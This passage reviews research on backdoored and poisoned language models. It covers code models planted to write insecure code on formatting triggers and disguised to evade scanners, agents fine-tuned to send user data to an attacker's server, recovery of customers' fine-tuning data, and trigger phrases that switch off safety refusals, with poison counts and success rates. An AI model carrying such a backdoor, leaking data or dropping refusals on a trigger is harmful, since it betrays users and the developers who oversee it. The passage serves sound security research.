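A model attacked in any of these three ways writes recognisably insecure code, however well the poison is hidden, so a company can catch it by scanning its finished programs. In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) built an attack called CodeBreaker to evade that check as well. They used GPT-4 to disguise vulnerabilities without removing them. Both the poisoned training data and the code written by the finished model evaded five standard scanners, as well as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 acting as reviewers. The trigger could be either text or code.

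The disguise works much less well against newer reviewers. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) followed CodeBreaker's method to make 300 disguised samples, half against standard scanners and half against GPT-4. The table gives the share of the samples disguised against GPT-4 in which each reviewer found the flaw.

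| Reviewer | Asked to find any flaws | Told which flaw to look for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12% | 22.67% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.67% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.67% | 100% |

Every sample was vulnerable, so the test doesn't show how often the newer models would wrongly flag safe code. Attackers can also use newer models. The same researchers used GPT-5 to produce vulnerable code that GPT-5 itself did not detect. But a poisoner can't revise the data once the victim has collected it, so any reviewing model released after that has an advantage.

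### Retests on newer models

The 2026 team, led by the same researcher as CodeBreaker, also rebuilt the older attacks on newer models. These included the Schuster team's attack with openly insecure code, both of the less visible forms, and CodeBreaker. The researchers tested versions with an inserted trigger and versions that relied only on the surrounding code. They call only the first kind a "backdoor", but the payload depends on a condition in both. They poisoned 84 models with seven billion parameters each, from the CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2 families, and six more with 14 to 34 billion. The planted vulnerabilities were cross-site scripting and two flaws in network code.

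The study was meant to test a scanner for poisoned models, so its main results concern detection, but one also shows that the poisoning had affected the models. When Yan and colleagues gave the 84 smaller models an ordinary prompt plus the first token of the insecure code, 82 completed the code consistently enough for the scanner to recover the whole payload. This is not an attack success rate, because in a real attack the model must begin the insecure code without being given its first token.

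There are few direct measurements on these newer models, and the results are less impressive. In CodeLlama, attacks using openly insecure code succeeded more often as the poisoned share of the 80,000 examples rose from about 0.2% to 5%. Another test used one trigger for three payloads, one plain and two disguised. The plain payload appeared in at least one of five completions for 8 of 20 prompts, and each disguised payload did so for 2 of 20. The three payloads probably interfered with each other, so these figures may understate how well a single disguised payload would work.

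All four older attacks have been repeated on models up to 20 times the size of the smaller CodeGen model, and these models can still learn the payloads. The success rates have not been reproduced in the same way. Most of the new runs used poison rates between 1% and 5%, which is 5 to 25 times the 0.2% in the TrojanPuzzle experiments. All three model families date from 2023 and 2024, so they are no longer current. Outside researchers can't use the closed models that many programmers now use, because they need a model they can retrain.

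### Code formatting as a trigger in larger models

Tran and colleagues attacked some of the largest models in this line of work. Their main target was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. They also attacked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers.

The trigger was the layout of the code. Many companies run an automatic formatter that adjusts spacing and line breaks without changing what the program does. The researchers found that 68% of the leading Python projects they reviewed enforce a particular style. Anyone who uses the formatter the attacker has chosen puts the trigger in every file, and the files look normal.

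This was direct tampering, in which a hypothetical attacker trains an open model, publishes it as a secure coding assistant and waits for people to download it. The table gives the share of prompts for which the 32-billion-parameter model wrote the flaw, in tests on real scripts relevant to each vulnerability. The model wrote only one completion per prompt, so this measure is stricter than requiring one success in ten completions.

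| Vulnerability | Poisoned, trigger style | Poisoned, no trigger | Unpoisoned, trigger style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing input checks | 90.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Path traversal | 64.8% | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| Command injection | 80.9% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 95.2% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| SQL injection | 35.3% | 1.1% | 4.2% |

The gap between triggered and untriggered prompts averaged 60 percentage points for Llama and 62.4 for the reasoning model. Neither size nor Llama's safety training prevented the attack. It is less clear whether reasoning could help, because the malicious training also shaped what the reasoning model wrote before its code and may have replaced its usual reasoning.

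The team compared formatting as a trigger with a fixed phrase modelled on Hubinger and colleagues' 2024 work. Formatting did at least as well as the phrase for every vulnerability in the table. The two tied on cross-site scripting, but the phrase succeeded in only 2.3% of tests for SQL injection. The researchers suggest that a model picks up formatting more easily because it runs through the whole file. If the attacker controls the training, a context trigger is evidently no weaker than a fixed phrase.

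The poisoned models were worse at programming than the paper's abstract suggests. It reports a loss of less than 5% on two standard tests, HumanEval and MBPP. In the detailed results, the original model scored 85.4% on HumanEval, while the poisoned versions scored 73.8% to 82.9%. On MBPP, the original scored 90.5% and the poisoned versions 80.7% to 84.4%. A customer who compared a poisoned version with the original would have reason to be suspicious, though a lower score alone would not point to a backdoor.

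### Could an outsider plant the same backdoor?

The formatting attack used far more poison than the earlier ones. Tran and colleagues had between about 14,000 and 33,000 training examples for each vulnerability, half of them poisoned. The attack failed when they mixed this set with more than 100,000 ordinary completions and trained on everything together, and the resulting models behaved like the original. It reached the rates in the table only after the team controlled the order of training, which an outsider who just contributes data can't do.

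The researchers blame the imbalance between poisoned and ordinary examples. That seems to conflict with the TrojanPuzzle experiments, where doubling the clean data made little difference to the effect of 160 poisoned files. The results may differ because the ordinary examples in this study competed more directly with the poisoned ones. The ordinary completions were split equally among five formatting styles, one of which was the trigger, so about 20,000 examples taught the model to complete files in that style normally. In the TrojanPuzzle data, probably fewer than 1% of the clean files involved the security decision under attack.

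If this explanation is right, the amount of clean data that contains the trigger matters more than the total amount of clean data. A rare phrase, like those in the gibberish experiments, appears in almost no clean examples however large the dataset grows. But if the trigger is a common context, the number of clean examples containing it grows with the dataset, so a fixed number of poisoned examples might not be enough. An experiment could test this by holding the total amount of clean data fixed and varying only how much of it contains the trigger.

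### Triggers that nobody planted

Models can also pick up trigger-like weaknesses from ordinary training. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, call these natural backdoors. They used an automated search on normally trained code models to find variable or function names that changed the output. The models were small or old by current standards, including CodeBERT, CodeT5, UniXcoder and versions of StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder with just over a billion parameters.

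The effect was strong in some models that classify code as defective or not. The names the search found reversed 62% to 74% of UniXcoder's classifications, depending on the direction of the change. The figures were 18% and 57% for CodeBERT and 3% and 10% for CodeT5. When the task was to describe or repair code, success rates ranged from about 1% to 22%. Backdoors that the team deliberately planted in the three defect detectors worked almost every time.

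Chen and colleagues trace part of the problem to bias in the training data. If a name occurs mostly in code labelled safe, the model may learn to treat that name as evidence of safety. In one example, a search for code that reads credentials from a file ranked an insecure snippet sixth, and renaming a single variable moved it up to second. The new name appeared in 3.7% of the Python samples the team checked, so a programmer could easily use it by accident.

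These weaknesses behave like backdoors, but nobody chose the trigger or the payload, so the term is debatable. Chen and colleagues distinguish them from adversarial inputs, which an attacker optimises to fool a model, arguing that natural triggers reflect real patterns in the training data. That argument fits the ordinary variable name well but some of their other examples poorly, because the team also found its triggers by optimisation. One string that made CodeBERT classify defective code as non-defective includes a word that appears nowhere in the relevant dataset. A weakness like that is closer to a jailbreak, where the attacker has to search for an input that works.

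The study also did not ask any model to write a new program, so it gives no evidence that an untampered model will produce insecure code on an accidental trigger. The formatting experiments are weak evidence that context can affect code security without poisoning. On a set of generated test scripts, the unpoisoned Qwen model wrote the path-traversal flaw for 29.3% of ordinary prompts and 15.7% of prompts in the trigger style. Some of that gap may come from differences between the prompts. But a tester who saw only those two numbers might suspect a backdoor that makes the model write less secure code whenever a certain formatter is absent. Comparing the model with a clean copy would show whether poisoning caused the gap, but a customer who downloads a model from an unknown supplier may not have one.

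## Leaks of private data on a trigger

A backdoor can also make a model leak private data directly, without an attacker first having to exploit insecure code. The data can come from the model's context (all the text it is working from in the current conversation), its training data, or records that an agent can look up with its tools.

| What leaks | Who could plant the backdoor | Victim | Recipient |
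|---|---|---|---|
| The system prompt, documents or messages in the context | Anyone who can poison the training data, or the model's supplier | The application's developer, or the people whose details are in the context | Whoever reads the model's answer |
| Private training data | The supplier of the model that a company fine-tunes | The company, and anyone its data describes | Anyone who knows the trigger and can query the finished model |
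| User data that an agent can look up | The model's supplier, a supplier of training data, or the owner of a website that the agent learns from | The agent's user | The owner of an outside server |

An attacker who wants data from a model's context usually has to read the model's answer to get it. Someone who types a trigger into their own chat learns only what the application was hiding from them, such as the system prompt or a retrieved document. To get another person's messages, the attacker would need the model to write to the attacker while those messages are in its context, as an email assistant might. An agent with tools removes that restriction because it can send the data to the attacker's server while it works for someone else.

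### Leaks that need no backdoor

Models can also leak data when nobody has tampered with them. A user can sometimes get a chatbot's system prompt by asking for it, or by using a jailbreak if the model refuses. This is called prompt extraction, and it relies on the model's ordinary tendency to follow instructions.

Language models also memorise parts of their training data without any tampering. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, measured this in seven untampered models whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. They prompted the six-billion-parameter GPT-J 5,000 times with only a blank email header, and its answers contained an average of 374 real addresses from those emails. Addresses repeated many times in the training data were much more likely to be recovered. Across all their runs, the team recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses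 that appeared once (0.2%) and 1,191 of the 4,422 that appeared at least 50 times (27%).

Much of what looks like leaked data is invented. In another test, a smaller model wrote an average of 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, and only 27 of them matched the Enron emails. Some of the others may have been real addresses from elsewhere in its training data, so 27 is a minimum, but counting every plausible address could greatly overstate the leak. Makhlouf and colleagues also planted a backdoor, but it disabled refusals, so its high success rate is not evidence about leaks.

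Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model worse at judging when to share private information. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) tested models on 493 scenarios in which an assistant has someone's personal details in its context and must decide whether to share them. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on a public set of sympathetic conversations reduced its accuracy by 24% relative to the original model, although the conversations contained no privacy violations. Fine-tuning on maths problems made almost no difference.

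To show that a backdoor increases leaks of private data, a study needs to compare the poisoned model with an unpoisoned one that had the same ordinary fine-tuning, and test both with and without the trigger. If the poisoned model leaks just as much without the trigger, the poisoning made it more prone to leaks in general but did not plant a backdoor. The study must also check the leaked values against the real data.

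### Private details in the context

Goel and colleagues also fine-tuned four models on examples in which an assistant freely used any personal information it could access if a trigger word was present, and asked for permission if it was not. The fine-tuned models protected privacy normally on ordinary inputs but leaked more personal information when the trigger appeared.

The trigger seems to have confined the damage. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the privacy scenarios fell by 65% when the team trained it on an equal mixture of permissive and cautious examples with no trigger to distinguish them. Clarke and colleagues similarly found that clean examples help a model separate the effect of a trigger from that of the task.

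However, the scenarios ask the model to choose between options, so they test its judgement rather than whether it would actually disclose data. The details would also go to whoever the assistant was dealing with, who might have no connection to the attacker. Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted a more direct payload during pretraining that makes the model repeat its context, which an attacker can use to get the system prompt.

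### Poisoning that makes models memorise more

Early work on stealing training data through poisoning did not use triggers. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), in *Truth Serum*, tested whether an attacker who can add text to a training set can learn more about other people's text in it. They hid a random six-digit number in about three million tokens of Wikipedia articles and trained small versions of GPT-2 on the result. The attacker then ranked all one million possible numbers by the probability the model gave each one after the text that preceded the hidden number.

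Without poisoning, the attacker needed a median of 9,018 guesses to reach the right number. With 64 poisoned insertions and control over the text before the secret, the median fell to 230. The team also measured the leak in bits, using a quantity called exposure:

exposure = log₂ *N* − log₂ *r*,

where *N* is the number of possible secrets and *r* is the rank of the true one. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses. The poisoned insertions alone raised average exposure from 7.4 to 9.2 bits, which means about 3.5 times fewer guesses. It reached 11.4 bits only when the attacker could also choose the text before the secret, so the headline result depends on an assumption that would often be unrealistic.

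Tramèr and colleagues also explain why more memorisation does not always mean a bigger leak. If an attacker suspects that a record is in the training data and adds many copies of it, the model will memorise the record whether or not the victim's copy was there, so the attacker learns nothing. A study of leaked training data must therefore compare models trained with and without the victim's record, and show that poisoning makes the two easier to tell apart.

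In *Teach LLMs to Phish*, Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) got models to write out longer secrets in full. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on a few dozen short, ordinary-looking poisoned sentences, and then on Enron emails with a 12-digit number added twice. With 50 poisoned sentences unrelated to the secret, the model produced all 12 digits in about 10% of runs. In other tests, the success rate reached as high as 80%, depending on how often the secret appeared and how much the attacker knew about the text around it. Models trained without the poisoned sentences never produced the number.

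These rates required the poison to come before the secret, and in most tests the attacker could query the model at every step of training. A real attacker would probably have to wait for the finished model. After another 1,000 steps of training on clean data, the model no longer produced the secret.

In both studies, the attacker prompts the model with text that matches or resembles what surrounded the secret. Anyone else who used such a prompt could also get the secret, because the poisoning strengthens memorisation but doesn't make the leak depend on a trigger.

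### Recovering a customer's fine-tuning data

A trigger lets an attacker extract private data from a model without exposing it to other users. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) considers a dishonest supplier who releases an open model that recites requests from its training data when given a certain instruction. A customer downloads the model, fine-tunes it on private pairs of requests and answers, and puts the result online. The supplier can then query it like any other user and use the instruction to extract the customer's requests.

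The attack recovers only the requests, which the team calls queries. The team argues that queries are more valuable than the answers because anyone who has them can get a capable model to write new answers.

The tests covered Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion. Two public datasets, one general and one partly about finance, stood in for the private data, with 5,000 examples from each. More than 99% of the customer's queries were absent from the supplier's own training data, so the models were not just repeating what the supplier had taught them. The models' general ability either barely changed or improved.

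The attack recovered up to 76.3% of the 5,000 queries word for word in the realistic case, where the supplier knew nothing about the customer's data. In an idealised case, where the supplier knew all the queries' opening words, the figure reached 94.9% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Larger models generally leaked more.

Those figures count the real queries that appeared somewhere in the output, but the output also contains many false ones. Even with correct opening words, the average overlap between an answer and the closest real query was only 20% to 49%, compared with 9% to 24% for models without the backdoor. The realistic tests collected 2,000 answers for each opening word. A supplier who tried 50 words would have 100,000 answers to sort through, and the customer might notice so many similar requests.

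One possible defence is to ask the model in ordinary language for its training data and see whether it recites more than it should. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tried this on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows the share of the customer's queries recovered.

| Model | With the attacker's instruction | With a differently worded request |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 9.1% | 4.6% |
| Backdoor with an ordinary-language trigger | 39.6% | 26.7% |
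| Backdoor with a meaningless trigger | 35.9% | 6.2% |

The clean model still recited 9.1% of the queries when given the ordinary-language instruction, so the backdoor added about 30 percentage points. Much of that gain did not depend on the exact trigger, since a differently worded request also recovered 26.7% of the queries from the backdoored model. A customer could notice this by comparing the model with a clean one. With a meaningless trigger, this comparison showed almost nothing unusual, but the attacker could still recover over a third of the queries.

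Fine-tuning for longer, another defence, could increase the leak because the model learned the customer's queries better. Differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can affect the model, reduced the leak but often made the model much less useful.

Several open-source fine-tuning tools train the customer's model by default to predict the queries as well as the answers, and the researchers say this is why it memorises the queries. If they are right, customers who train only on the answers should be much safer from the attack.

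These results assume an attacker who supplies the model and has full control over it before its release. They do not show that an outsider could plant the same backdoor by publishing poisoned text. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025) also assumes an attacker who releases a tampered model. The victim merges this model with others by combining their weights into a single model, and the attacker then uses an instruction to extract private data.

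### Agents that send out user data

An agent can leak data that was never in its training set, and the attacker does not have to query the agent. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, fine-tuned agents to look up a user's stored details and send them to an attacker's server when the user's request contained a context trigger, which consisted of one to five ordinary terms from the user's field.

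The researchers tested Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), Mistral Nemo (12 billion) and OpenAI's gpt-oss (20 billion). The intended victims were livestreamers, people caring for someone with Alzheimer's disease, and students of AI. The researchers tested each configuration on 1,000 requests containing the trigger, and the attack succeeded on 94.3% to 98.8% of them. On 5,000 general questions without the trigger, the backdoor activated 0.8% to 1.2% of the time if the trigger was a single word and at most 0.3% of the time if it was longer. Scores on a test of general conversation fell by less than 1%.

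An untampered agent has no reason to contact the attacker's server, so the fine-tuning almost certainly caused these leaks. The false activation rates are less informative because the test used general questions, which seldom concern livestreaming or dementia care. It does not show how often the backdoor would activate for someone who works in one of those fields but does not use the trigger words. False activations matter to the attacker because unexpected connections to an unknown server could expose the backdoor.

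The attacker must fine-tune an open model, persuade people to download and run it, and operate a server that the agent can reach. The agent must also have access to stored user data and permission to make outside connections. Zhang and Pei ran their tests in a closed environment with invented users, and counted a success when the agent looked up the data and then called the attacker's server. A company that allowed connections only to approved addresses could block that call even if the backdoor worked.

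Zhang and Pei also estimate that an attacker could collect about 7.8 items from a ten-item profile over five turns of conversation. They calculated this figure rather than observing it, and they call it an upper bound because it assumes that the user keeps answering questions and stays on the subject. The estimate falls steeply if users often stop or change topic.

An outsider may be able to plant a similar backdoor without supplying the model. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, poisoned the training data of agents with 3 to 8 billion parameters that did customer-service tasks or browsed the web. A small number of poisoned examples made an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time. A test counted as a success only if the agent sent data to the attacker's chosen address, so other leaks would not have raised the score.

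The team compared three ways to plant the backdoor. The attacker could supply poisoned examples, publish a base model that already contained the backdoor, or tamper with the websites and tools that an agent encounters while a developer is collecting training data. The third method exploits a common way to save money, which is to record a powerful agent at work and train a cheaper one to imitate it. If prompt injection on a web page makes the powerful agent misbehave, the recording becomes a poisoned training example, so the attacker never needs access to the dataset.

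An attacker could also use prompt injection against the finished agent, but a page that contains only a trigger gives a filter less to detect than one that contains injected instructions. Boisvert and colleagues report that four models designed to block harmful behaviour failed to prevent the leaks.

It is less clear how easily an attacker could poison enough recordings. In the experiments with tampered websites and tools, 200 of the 4,000 customer-service examples and 1,242 of the 54,000 web-browsing examples contained the attack. The researchers chose how much of the environment to compromise. The owner of a single website could poison that many examples only if the powerful agent visited the site unusually often.

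## Safety refusals switched off by a trigger phrase

A universal jailbreak backdoor is a planted phrase that makes a model answer any harmful request it would normally refuse. Rando and Tramèr (2023) introduced the attack in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*.

An attacker who knows the trigger phrase doesn't need to find a jailbreak, which has become hard on some models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. The testers found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A planted phrase would be most useful to an attacker on models like the last two.

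### Why the behaviour has to generalise

The poisoned data can cover only a few harmful requests, so the model has to learn from them that the trigger phrase lifts refusals in general, including on topics absent from that data. It also has to answer each request differently, whereas a model with a gibberish backdoor can respond to every prompt in the same way, and an agent with a planted command can issue the same command every time.

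Earlier attacks on fine-tuning had narrower aims. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), for example, used about 100 poisoned examples to make models misjudge the sentiment of text containing a chosen phrase.

A pretrained model can already write harmful text, and safety training teaches it to refuse, so the backdoor only has to suppress the refusal. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) gives some evidence of how this could work inside Meta's open model Llama 2 (the 7-billion-parameter version). The researchers compared the model's internal activity on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to find a signal associated with refusing. This signal was weaker when a trigger appeared earlier in the conversation, even though the user's request was identical. If refusals on every topic depend on the same signal, a trigger that suppresses it would work on every topic.

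### Poisoning human preferences

Rando and Tramèr attacked reinforcement learning from human feedback, the process that turned early language models into chatbots that refuse harmful requests. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 conversations, in which annotators had marked the less harmful of two answers.

They first fine-tuned the pretrained models on the preferred answers to get basic chatbots. They then trained a reward model, which gives a score *r*(*p*, *x*) to an answer *x* to a prompt *p*. For each pair of answers, training reduces the quantity

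−ln σ( *r*(*p*, *x*⁺) − *r*(*p*, *x*⁻) ),

where *x*⁺ is the answer the annotator preferred, *x*⁻ is the other one, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The quantity is small when the preferred answer scores much higher. In the last step, reinforcement learning with this reward model trained the chatbot on the same prompts, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

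The attacker in this scenario is one of the annotators. In Anthropic's data, the same person wrote the prompt and ranked the answers, so a dishonest annotator could put the trigger in a harmful prompt and vote for the more harmful answer. A search for harmful prompts would not expose the attack, because honest annotators also write harmful prompts to teach the model what to refuse. Rando and Tramèr simulated the attacker by altering a random share of the existing conversations.

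The table shows how often the reward model gave the harmless answer the higher score.

| Poisoned share | Poisoned conversations | 7 billion, no trigger | 7 billion, trigger | 13 billion, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 1,276 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 2,127 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
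| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

With just 0.5% poison, both reward models' accuracy fell below the 50% expected from random guessing when the trigger was present, so they favoured the harmful answer more often than not. Completely reversing the smaller model's judgement would give an accuracy of about 26%, and 10% poison came close to that. Accuracy without the trigger did not fall, so a developer who tested the reward model on ordinary conversations would not have noticed anything wrong. Six other triggers had similar effects.

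The chatbots were much harder to corrupt than the reward model. The researchers gave each chatbot 224 prompts it had not trained on, with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with an unpoisoned reward model. The backdoor appeared in both chatbot sizes only when the attacker had poisoned 5% of the data, ten times the share that corrupted the reward model, and it was stronger at 10%. Answers to prompts without the trigger stayed as harmless as before. These results are average reward scores, not attack success rates, so they can't be compared directly with the percentages in later studies.

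### Why the second step resisted

The attacker writes prompts and votes on answers, but doesn't write the chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. Training can only reinforce answers the chatbot produces, so if it rarely gives a harmful one, even a thoroughly corrupted reward model has few harmful answers to reward.

More poisoned data helps the attacker in two ways. It makes the reward model more confident in its wrong judgements, and it puts more triggered prompts into the reinforcement learning stage, where the chatbot can learn that harmful answers score well. The second effect requires the developer to use the same prompts for reward model training and reinforcement learning, which Rando and Tramèr call a crucial assumption. They also suggest that the training process can withstand some bad data because honest annotators often disagree.

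When all the poisoned conversations were about murder, a poisoning rate of 3% was enough to make the chatbot give harmful answers on that topic. This was less than the broader backdoor needed, but the effect carried over poorly to other topics. The result is fairly direct evidence that a universal backdoor requires more poisoned data than a specific one.

These experiments provide little evidence on whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the dataset matters, because the dataset was always the same size. Rando and Tramèr tentatively favour the share. Two passes of reinforcement learning over data with 3% poison showed the chatbot more poisoned prompts than one pass with 5%, yet produced a weaker backdoor. This comparison isn't conclusive, though, because a model may learn less from a repeated example than from a new one.

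Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested the attack on direct preference optimisation, using the same dataset and three models of about 7 billion parameters. Poisoned examples chosen at random still had to make up 4% to 5% of the data, although the method has no separate reward model to corrupt, which might be expected to make the attack easier. An attacker who could study a copy of the victim's model to choose which examples to poison needed only about 0.5%. Few outsiders have such a copy, and the best examples to poison for one model were mostly not the best for another.

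*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used direct preference optimisation with 10% poisoned pairs to plant negative remarks about AI rather than disabled refusals. The preference the models learned from these pairs carried over only partly to their answers on new prompts.

### Reinforcement learning with automatic checks

Reinforcement learning does not always resist poisoning so well. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the kind that replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as a test of whether a maths answer is correct. The attacker adds tasks to the training set but can't change the check or write the model's answers. The attacker designs these tasks so that a refusal earns no reward.

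The team added 200 poisoned tasks to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 maths, science or programming tasks. They trained five models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters each. With the trigger, the poisoned models gave harmful answers in an average of 69% of tests. Without it, their scores on the team's safety measure were within one point of those of models trained on clean tasks.

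The trigger in this study is a long block of instructions and examples rather than a short phrase, so it closely resembles an ordinary jailbreak prompt. But models trained only on clean tasks gave harmful answers to the same prompts in about 15% of tests, so most of the effect came from the poisoning.

### A few dozen examples in fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the attacker can write the answers as well as the prompts. Rando and Tramèr also tried this, with 5% and 10% of the data poisoned, and found that the backdoor did not extend to new prompts and topics. They concluded that reinforcement learning was what made the backdoor universal.

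Souly and colleagues got the opposite result two years later. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished assistant that already refused harmful requests, on three kinds of example:

- ordinary requests with helpful answers;
- harmful questions with refusals;
- harmful questions that contained the trigger, with harmful answers.

The second and third kinds were always equal in number. The researchers removed training questions that resembled the test questions, so a model could not succeed by memorising answers. GPT-4o judged whether each response complied.

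Attack success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples, while the total size of the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000. The team fitted a formula to the results,

*S* ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*k*),

where *S* is the attack success rate, *n* is the total number of examples and *k* is the number of poisoned ones. To reach a success rate of 80%, the formula requires about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 34 out of 100,000. The poison rate falls from 3% to 0.034%, but the attacker's work barely changes. Other formulas might fit as well, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

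Without the trigger, the models kept refusing. The team examined in detail one model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and none that didn't. When the phrase was similar but incorrect, it complied 7% of the time.

That model refused 39% of harmless questions that merely sounded dangerous, up from 6% before fine-tuning, and its score on an easy science test fell from 95% to 75%. But a model fine-tuned without poison refused 29% of the harmless questions and scored only 50% on the science test. The fine-tuning data as a whole seems to have caused most of these changes, so a drop in ordinary performance would not have been evidence of a backdoor.

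The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The amount of clean data again made little difference. The model needed more poisoned examples than Llama did, and the researchers could not tell why because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains its models.

Two differences may explain why fine-tuning produced a universal backdoor for Souly and colleagues but not for Rando and Tramèr in 2023. Souly and colleagues started with an assistant that already had a general habit of refusing, whereas Rando and Tramèr started with pretrained models that had yet to learn one. The matched refusals may also have helped, since they show the model that the trigger determines whether to refuse or answer. That would fit Clarke and colleagues' finding that clean examples of the same task can strengthen a backdoor. Neither study tested which difference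 mattered.

The attack needs few examples, but it assumes that the attacker can write both the prompt and the answer in each one and get them into a dataset that developers often check by hand. The answers in this experiment were openly harmful, so a reviewer or a filter for dangerous content could have caught them.

### Poison with no harmful answers

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, removed that weakness. Their poisoned examples answered harmful questions with only a word of agreement, and the training data contained no harmful answers. They tested Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, using 5 to 250 poisoned examples in training sets of 1,000 to 10,000.

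With more than about 50 poisoned examples, the Llama models began nearly every triggered answer with the word of agreement. In 60% to 80% of cases, they went on to give harmful content they had not learned in fine-tuning. The threshold was about the same for both models and all dataset sizes. Whether the trigger was a common word or a rare one made little difference.

This backdoor was less strictly tied to its trigger than the one with openly harmful answers. Without the trigger, the poisoned 1-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to as many as 15% of the test questions, all of which the original model had refused. A careful developer who compared the model's refusals before and after fine-tuning might notice this.

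GPT-3.5-Turbo learned to say the word of agreement just as reliably, but then stopped, so it gave almost no harmful answers. Tan and colleagues attribute this to stronger safety training. A simpler possibility is that GPT-3.5 copied the poisoned examples more exactly, since every answer in them ended after one word. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the result shows that a high rate of apparent compliance does not establish a jailbreak backdoor, and that researchers need to check what the model says after agreeing.

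The team also tried poisoned examples in which both the questions and the answers were harmless. The smaller Llama model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of harmful questions with the trigger and 5% without it. This attack was much weaker and needed about 150 examples, but neither the questions nor the answers would look dangerous to a reviewer.

### Are larger or newer models easier to poison?

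Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% (100) were harmful. In one set, the harmful examples were helpful answers to harmful requests. Larger models were generally quicker to learn to give harmful answers. After five passes over the data, harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.15 higher for each tenfold increase in model size, assuming the paper's regression uses the natural logarithm.

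This is weaker evidence about backdoors than it may appear, because the harmful answers in that set had no trigger and the models became generally more willing to answer. The only set with a trigger taught models to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. Larger models seemed to learn this behavior faster too, but the trend was not statistically significant.

The scoring may also exaggerate the effect of model size. The score depends on how specific and convincing an answer is, as well as on whether it complies, so a more capable model can score higher without being easier to poison.

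Other results on size are mixed. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* found that a 3-billion-parameter model misjudged triggered text more than twice as often as one with 770 million. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In the 2025 study, the larger versions of one model family, Google's Gemma 2, appeared harder to poison.

Few tests have used models released in 2026. *Patcher* (2026), which studies how to repair models with universal jailbreak backdoors, used only models released in 2024. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including two newer ones, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters and Gemma 4 with 12 billion. The backdoor, planted by fine-tuning, worked more than 90% of the time on average. If it had failed completely on even one model, the average could not have exceeded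 87.5%, so the newer models are evidently not immune.

### Why not just remove the refusals?

Anyone who can fine-tune a model can usually remove its refusals openly, so a secret phrase may seem pointless. OpenAI's moderation system stopped Bowen and colleagues from fine-tuning GPT-4o on their original harmful data, but it let through a slightly altered version in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. GPT-4o refused 94% of the test prompts before this fine-tuning and 4% afterward, without any trigger.

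For an attacker who controls a model and only wants harmful answers from it, a backdoor just adds work. A backdoor becomes useful when someone else will run the model. The attacker can publish a model that passes safety tests, wait for a company to build a product on it, and then use the trigger phrase on that product. This gives the attacker little information they couldn't get from their own copy, but it lets them embarrass the company or misuse any tools it has connected to the model. The 2026 tests on Qwen and Gemma assume this kind of attacker, with full control over the fine-tuning.

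An attacker who only contributes training data, however, never has the weights and can't fine-tune the finished model, which may be far more capable than anything they could run themselves. If their data removed the model's refusals for everyone, the developer would probably notice before release, so the attack needs a trigger.

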